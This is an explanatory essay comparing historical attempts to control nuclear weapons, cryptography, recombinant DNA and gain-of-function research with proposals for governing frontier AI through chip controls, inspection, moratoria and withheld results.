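# Historical cases of regaining control over dangerous technologies, and what they show about controlling advanced AI

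## What it means to regain control of a dangerous technology

States and scientists have several times tried to limit a dangerous technology after it existed, or after its discoverers understood that it soon could. The largest effort concerns nuclear weapons, which the United States first built and used in 1945. Others concern chemical and biological weapons, genetic engineering and strong encryption. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies have looked to these efforts for guidance on artificial intelligence (AI), especially frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. They fear that these models could help small groups make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, and that people could lose control of the models.

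"Control" has two meanings in this debate. Engineers use it for the technical problem of getting an AI system to do what its operators intend and to stop when they tell it to. The historical cases bear on the other meaning, which is whether people acting together, through governments, professions or companies, can decide who builds a technology, how fast and for what purpose. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short essay by three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, on AI far more capable than people, treats the two separately. It calls for coordination among developers and an international inspectorate, and describes making such a system safe as a further, unsolved research problem. Inspectors cannot solve that problem, but they might give the people working on it more time.

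### Four kinds of collective control

Collective control comes in at least four forms, and governments can achieve one while failing at the rest.

Governments can limit who has a dangerous technology. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and political scientist Graham Allison count 186 countries that have pledged under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) not to build nuclear arsenals. President Kennedy had feared that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the bomb by the 1970s. According to Vermeer's RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), dozens of countries could have built or acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten ever did. The treaty let the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep theirs, so it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without removing the danger of existing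 arsenals.

Limiting the use of a dangerous technology is a separate achievement. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even though the American and Soviet arsenals together held more than 60,000 weapons at their peaks. No treaty that the nuclear powers have joined bans such use outright. They have refrained largely because of deterrence, the threat of unbearable retaliation. This restraint is not secure. Vermeer points to Russia's warnings that it might use "tactical" nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

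A research community can also slow a technology down. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until someone had assessed the hazards. This was a moratorium, an agreed, temporary halt to a defined kind of work. Restraint is a broader term for any decision, temporary or permanent, not to develop, deploy or spread a technology when one could. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

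Reversing the spread of a dangerous technology is rarer. South Africa is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons it built itself. It made six and dismantled them around 1990. The government gave up the weapons and the programme behind them, but its engineers still knew how to build a bomb.

### Fissile material

Outsiders can exert some control over nuclear weapons because every such weapon needs fissile material, which is hard to make. Without it, a state cannot build a bomb, even with a good design. The fissile material in a weapon is plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 or plutonium-239 atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei in turn. If enough of the material sits close together, each round of splitting is larger than the last,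 and the reaction spreads through the mass in about a millionth of a second.

Neither material can be mined in usable form. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, where the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so plants link thousands of them in chains, each passing slightly richer gas to the next. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent, and the same machines can make both. Enriching uranium enough for a power station takes well over half the work of reaching weapons grade.

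Plutonium is made in reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over a matter of days. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. Enrichment plants and reactors are both dual-use, meaning they have peaceful and harmful uses, so a government cannot tell a weapons programme from an energy programme just by finding the equipment. But the plants are specialised, and they produce a substance that an inspector can weigh.

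### Chips, training runs and model weights

Frontier AI also depends on things that are expensive and hard to make. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out close to random. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of words. In later rounds, developers adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions and solves problems. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there are so many steps that training requires enormous computing power, which researchers call compute and measure in arithmetic operations. To get enough, developers connect many thousands of specialised chips in data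 centres that can draw as much electricity as a city.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and few can afford them in large numbers. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution paper by the historian Niall Ferguson, lists the physical and financial limits on the AI race, including the number of advanced chip plants, the number of lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), the electricity supply, and the capacity of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of spending in five years. These limits are why chips are compared with fissile material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. It identifies a group of proposals that would govern the supply of advanced chips much as governments have tried to govern plutonium and enriched uranium.

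The similarity between AI chips and fissile material weakens once training is over. A state needs more fissile material to build a second bomb, but a company can reuse the same chips for its next training run. Training also produces a file of model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. They still need chips to run it, and a great many to run it for millions of users, so access to hardware somewhat limits even someone who steals the weights.

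Some of the four kinds of control therefore look more promising for AI than others. A government can limit who trains frontier models by limiting who gets the chips, which is why the US Department of Commerce has used export controls. The companies that host the models can limit how they are used, as long as those companies hold the only copies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose slowing development through a coalition led by the United States and China, which would cap the scale of training runs and restrict dangerous research but leave people the AI applications they already have. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes a milder plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asks that progress go slowly enough for safety work and outside evaluators to keep up, and says this does not mean halting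 training. Undoing spread looks least promising, because after a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can collect all the copies the way South Africa collected its six bombs.

### The argument from precedent

Those who find encouragement in this history are relying on an argument that one can set out in four steps:

1. People regained some control of earlier dangerous technologies.
2. Historians can identify the means they used.
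3. Those means, or equivalents, are available for AI.
4. So collective control of AI is feasible.

The conclusion is modest, since someone could accept it and still expect governments to act too late or not at all. It is also as vague as the phrase "some control" in premise 1. Each case is evidence only for the kind of control people achieved in it. We can learn little from eight decades without nuclear war about whether states can stop a line of research, or from a pause among biologists about whether rival powers would give up a weapon.

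Premise 2 depends on knowing why governments gave up a technology, and the reasons are often hard to recover. Maas finds that governments sometimes dropped a technology because of its risks, their treaty commitments or public pressure. In other cases they thought it unworkable or too expensive, or infighting between institutions ended the project. A government can copy a treaty but can hardly plan on infighting. Maas also suspects that people underestimate how common restraint has been, because they remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they didn't. If he is right, premise 1 is stronger than it looks, but premise 2 is still difficult to establish.

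The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A method may be technically feasible, because inspectors could count chips and watch data centres, but still unusable because governments will not let the inspectors in. Vermeer's answer depends on how AI develops. An international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. If AI turns out to be dangerous but easy to obtain, he thinks the governance of genetic engineering might be a better model.

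### Who relies on it

Kissinger and Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* that even enemies racing to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions found "islands of shared interests". Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep the bomb from other states and from terrorists. They agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, banned tests in the atmosphere, and limited missile defences in 1972. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Kissinger and Allison saw a brief opportunity for a similar understanding on AI, because only the United States and China could then train the most advanced models. They wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to begin with a private conversation and to set up an advisory group of scientists from both countries. Formal negotiations would follow among the states with advanced AI programmes, leading to an agency comparable to the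 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

Kissinger and Allison did not think that every kind of control was open to the two powers. Elon Musk had called for a six-month pause in AI development, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for abolishing AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus for a global governing body. Kissinger and Allison dismissed all three ideas as repeats of failed nuclear-era proposals, such as the 1946 plan to put atomic weapons under an international authority, because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They claimed that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. This claim may be too strong, since Maas notes that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons ("death dust"), although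 all three went on to have atomic bombs to rely on instead.

Kissinger and Allison also conceded three differences between AI and nuclear technology. Companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear development. AI is digital, which makes it harder to observe and count than warheads. It also advances too fast for lengthy negotiations. This speed is a problem for their own proposal. The arms control they admire developed over decades, but they wanted limits on AI in place before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts at the time expected within five years.

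Company leaders have drawn on the same history. The OpenAI essay of May 2023 said that superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA", with power to inspect any project above a capability or compute threshold, require audits and restrict deployment. The essay said that tracking compute and energy use might make this workable. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also proposed an IAEA equivalent, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited the agency as a model when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the atomic bomb. Anthropic has cited the 1987 missile treaty as a precedent for verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. In the passage that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations'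 *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company added that such arrangements took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

In September 2026, Altman and Amodei called for global cooperation on AI at the UN Security Council. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

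Scholars of nuclear policy disagree about how useful the nuclear comparison is for AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue against it in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, observes that Americans have used the nuclear past to argue for racing as well as for control. In 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI first. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda is more hopeful about verification, arguing in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that people trying to verify limits on AI can learn from the long and difficult history of verifying limits on nuclear weapons.

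## Withholding results: fission physicists in 1939–40 and cryptographers since the 1970s

Physicists were the first to try to control nuclear weapons, and they began before anyone knew whether such a weapon could work. They had no fissile material to guard and no government support, so they tried to keep their results out of the journals that German physicists read. From the 1970s the US government wanted academic cryptographers, who design and break codes, to withhold results similarly. The question of whether to withhold results came up again in December 2026, after AI companies had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

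### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's reply

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission in uranium. The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the form he then imagined, and suspected him of wanting to profit from the patent. They also objected to secrecy in science on principle.

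When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard took his plan to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

The answer depended on how many neutrons each fission releases. Many escape or disappear into other atoms, so a chain reaction needs well over one per fission. By mid-March the Columbia physicists and a group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie had both found that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia group put the number at about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

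The Columbia physicists were finishing their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing. Szilard and his friends then tried to persuade everyone else working on fission to delay publication too. Under their plan, authors would still send papers to the journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would wait to print them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

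Joliot refused to withhold his results. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees loosely connected to Columbia. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A misleading American press release had also persuaded the French that the main result was already public. Early in April he cabled that "my opinion is to publish now", and on 22 April *Nature* published his group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

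It is hard to say how much delay Joliot's silence would have caused. Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that, after learning of fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. No pact could have hidden the idea for long. Counting the neutrons was harder because it required a powerful radioactive source and an ingenious experiment, and Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were then attempting it. Silence from both groups might have delayed other governments by some months.

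### The American censorship of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. President Roosevelt's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy, and in April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already begun withholding results. In February he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper, whose calculations indicated a strong possibility that a reactor would work. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a draft predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route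 to a bomb. He delayed publication at Szilard's request.

The *Physical Review* of 15 June nevertheless carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a system that worked. Breit, who chaired a small committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him any paper touching on fission before printing it. His committee released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research,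 and physicists ran it without government help.

Breit's plan closely resembled the one Szilard had failed to get adopted a year earlier. But Breit held an official position, nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

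### Did the secrecy mislead Germany?

The best-known argument that the censorship worked concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material made of light atoms that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. The moderator must absorb almost no neutrons. In spring 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked too.

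In Germany, Walther Bothe's measurements suggested that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German project turned instead to heavy water, in which a heavier isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Later work undermines this account. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), from a team led by Patrick Park of Princeton, finds that Fermi and Bothe both relied on a wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, so neither man's absorption result is sound as it stands. Bothe was still right that the graphite available in Germany would not work, because it was contaminated with boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. According to EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, Fermi's tests in January 1941 were just as discouraging as Bothe's,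 and American prospects improved only later that year, when a petroleum coke containing very little boron was found in Pennsylvania. Germany's difficulty therefore came at least partly from its materials.

Fermi's figure might still have prompted the Germans to ask why their graphite was worse. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed it. Wellerstein (2013) warns in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that Germany's failure to build a bomb isn't good evidence that secrecy in general worked, since German officials may have received information and disbelieved it. The historian Mark Walker instead attributes the failure to a belief among German officials and scientists that nobody could develop nuclear weapons in time to use them in the war. Many historians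 think the secretly recorded conversations of captured German scientists confirm his account, which Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises.

### Missing papers and stolen ones

The censorship also alerted the Soviets to the American work. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron striking it. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals for responses to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Ord, who dates the Soviet realisation to 1940, doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this side effect.

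Something similar happened after the US government published the Smyth Report in August 1945. The report was an official account of the bomb project, meant to show what scientists could and could not discuss. For the second version, officials removed a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem mattered.

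Spies got far more information. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's secret study of the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, later supplied detailed documents on the plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate put the total from spies at 10,000 typewritten pages. Historians often credit this material with bringing forward the first Soviet bomb test, in 1949, by one to two years. Breit's committee could keep a paper out of a journal, but it could not stop a trusted colleague from passing on information that he thought the Soviet Union, then an ally, ought to have.

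Katja Grace studied Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to see whether someone who foresaw a dangerous technology had managed to reduce its risks. MIRI's summary, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), describes mixed results. His 1934 patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention, but his later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print, encouraged further secrecy and "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation". The delay may have mattered little, because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons.

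Ord credits Szilard with successes too, especially the suppression of Turner's paper, but he is more pessimistic about keeping secrets for long. He estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. He expects similar leaks from AI developers, and concludes that a company must do safety research while it builds a powerful system, because it cannot plan to use its lead to make the system safe afterwards.

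He also describes how secrecy can harm the people keeping it. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it could not, and they were right, but nobody outside the project could check their work. Hatz cites a similar objection from Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can damage deliberation within an organisation and the trust that cooperation requires.

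### Cryptography from 1977 to 2000

Secrecy is harder to justify in cryptography, because publishing an attack on a code also warns the people who use it. Until the 1970s, nearly all advanced American work on codes took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Then university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key.

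The best-known version is RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1977. A user chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, keeps them private, and publishes their product, N, and another number, e. To encrypt a message, written as a number m, anyone can raise m to the power e, divide by N and send the remainder. Decrypting the message takes a further number that is easy to calculate from p and q. No efficient way to find p and q from a large N was publicly known.

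In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might be breaking the law. US export rules classed cryptography as a munition, and he argued that presenting research at an international meeting could count as exporting it. The MIT researchers had offered their paper to any reader of *Scientific American* who sent a stamped envelope, but they stopped mailing copies while lawyers reviewed the issue. At Stanford, Martin Hellman presented his students' results himself at a conference that October, because the university's lawyers thought it safer for a professor to take the risk. The government prosecuted no one, and MIT resumed its mailings. In 1978 the Justice Department advised that using the export rules to block publication of privately developed cryptographic ideas would violate the First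 Amendment.

Bobby Inman, who had become the NSA's director in July 1977, tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought the review was unnecessary and threatened open research. The NSA had briefly imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978. Many researchers took part, but the arrangement depended on the agreement of everyone who had a copy of a paper. In 1989 Xerox held back work by Ralph Merkle at the agency's request, but someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

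By then the government was more concerned about software than papers. In the 1990s it generally limited exported encryption to 40-bit keys. A key of that length has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a group of ordinary computers to try them all. American companies complained that foreign competitors could sell stronger products. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people could export legally and scan back into a computer. Federal courts began to treat source code as protected speech. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The government abandoned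 most of the limits in January 2000.

In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, which let attackers force modern browsers to use them.

### AI and encryption in December 2026

The latest dispute is over discoveries AI companies made while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies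 have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Two days before the statement, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) noted that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed this. VandeHei also reported that the Trump administration had asked for a pause, though it was unclear whether every company complied. By 8 December the NSA was disputing such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

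In their joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They announced no pause in research, and cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) in Fortune the day before. She supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to fix a system already in use. She opposes slowing the research, because trust in a code comes from its surviving attacks and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the case supports her second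 reason, since two companies found weaknesses independently.

Her argument does not address the NSA's other reported worry. VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. If a spy copied the files, a foreign laboratory could immediately get an attack it was years from finding, and Ord's history of the Manhattan Project gives reason to take that risk seriously. Pausing the work would leave less to steal, but defenders would also know less about which systems to replace first.

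### When withholding bought time

Withholding a result can keep it from outsiders for a few years or for much longer, as two discoveries from the 1970s show. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, devised essentially the RSA method in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but the MIT researchers reinvented it after four years. In 1974 IBM engineers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack codes by comparing how they scramble similar messages. IBM kept the method secret at the NSA's urging, and outside researchers did not publish it until 1990. Academic interest in public-key cryptography was growing quickly in the mid-1970s, but few people outside government then studied how to break the kind of code IBM was designing.

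Withholding lasts longest when few people are looking for the same thing and all of them agree to keep quiet. In 1939 one refusal ended the attempt. Breit was more successful partly because he could reach American authors through a few editors and offer the authors credit later. It also helps if outsiders do not know that there is anything to find. Flerov guessed at a bomb project just from missing papers. Anthropic and OpenAI have now told every rival laboratory that some widely used codes have undiscovered flaws, though they could hardly have urged people to replace those codes without giving a reason.

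Withholding a result is most useful when someone can use the delay to remove the danger. IBM had already strengthened its code against the attack it was hiding, so its customers were safer when others discovered the method. The fission physicists had no such remedy and could only hope that the Allies would build a bomb first. Today's defenders can switch to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to it by the first half of 2027, but other organisations may take much longer, and new codes cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

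## Pausing research: from recombinant DNA in 1974 to AI in 2026

A moratorium stops the experiments themselves, whereas the physicists who withheld their fission results in 1940 kept experimenting. The organisers must describe the forbidden work precisely enough for researchers to tell whether a planned experiment is covered, and they need some leverage over anyone who continues anyway. They also have to decide what will end the pause, which is difficult because often the only way to find out whether an experiment is dangerous is to do something close to it. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 comparison of bans in biology, quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who took part in the best-known of these pauses, asking how anyone could learn the truth "without taking a minimum of risk".

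### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor about her next experiment. She planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the altered bacteria might cause cancer in people, and he urged Berg to stop the work. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack and a colleague also drafted a warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it. Berg saw no real danger at first. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz dropped the experiment anyway, partly because she already had doubts about genetic engineering itself.

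Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, copied frog genes in bacteria with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco. Many laboratories would soon be able to do what Mertz had given up. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

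Most of molecular biology could continue during the pause. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to draw up rules. The committee proposed an international meeting early in 1975, so everyone knew roughly when the pause would end. Berg later wrote that scientists universally observed the pause, although many disliked it.

About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, these followed two principles, that researchers should plan containment into every experiment and that it should be as strong as the estimated risk required. The participants defined four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent* treats as the meeting's most significant result. The lowest level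 required only ordinary laboratory care, while the highest required airlocks and rooms kept at lower pressure than the outside so that air leaked in and not out. For riskier work, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments seemed too dangerous to do at all.

Nobody had measured these risks. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that the participants knew their first estimates would be largely intuitive and expected to revise them. In June 1976 the NIH turned the scheme into guidelines, and scientists who broke them could lose their federal grants. Western Europe had its own advisory committee under the European Molecular Biology Organization, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes its work from 1975 to 1980. NIH researchers then tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into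 *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

The moratorium held for seven months. The danger turned out to be much smaller than Pollack had feared, so the pause may have prevented little harm, but it gave scientists time to write rules they could loosen as they learned more.

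### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained later in 1975 that the scientists had been making public policy in private. Yi reports that historians have since criticised the meeting as technocratic, because participants discussed technical risk and set aside ethical and social questions, and as exclusionary, because few of the people the technology might affect had any say. Ethan Signer, a biologist who taught Mertz at MIT, had already raised such questions, asking who would decide how gene manipulation was used and on whom.

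Money was one of the missing subjects. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques of recombinant DNA. The university argued that a patent would help it regulate the technology's safety, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, and several groups began racing to clone the gene for insulin. In 1977 researchers at UCSF broke the new rules by using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. Scientists had kept to the pause when they were competing to publish, but within three years they could also make fortunes.

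The organisers could reasonably argue that a meeting on every consequence of genetic engineering would probably not have agreed on anything in four days. But outsiders were also able to judge technical risks. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study them. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed with a few precautions beyond the NIH's.

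### Bird flu and the power of funders

In late 2011 news emerged that two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals.

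The pause lasted a year because governments needed longer to settle their rules, and no one is known to have broken it. An attempt to withhold details of the results failed. A US advisory board had asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave them out, but it reversed its advice in March 2012 and the journals published both papers in full. The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, except in the United States and other countries that had not yet set conditions for the work.

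The US government imposed the next pause. In 2014 workers at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House suspended funding for "gain-of-function" experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible. This stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten resume. The suspension lasted until December 2017, when the government adopted a review procedure for such proposals.

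Officials could enforce the pause by withholding funding, so they did not need inspectors. Deciding which experiments it covered was harder. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover experiments on hybrid bat coronaviruses that EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics have disputed that decision ever since.

President Trump ordered a new funding pause in May 2025, one day before a stricter review policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect. His order ended federal support for dangerous gain-of-function work in China and other "countries of concern" and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a replacement policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for the replacement policy, and the NIH suspended dozens of studies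 in the meantime. As in 2014, the government had no comparable control over research it did not fund, and the order only asked officials to propose ways of governing that research.

### Gene-edited babies and mirror bacteria

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. This norm has no end date. It covers embryos intended for pregnancy, whose edits later generations would inherit, but not laboratory research.

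He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke it. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. He had put his own money into the project, and Chinese investigators found that he had used a forged ethics certificate. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none alerted the public. Withholding grants or refusing to publish his paper could not have stopped him.

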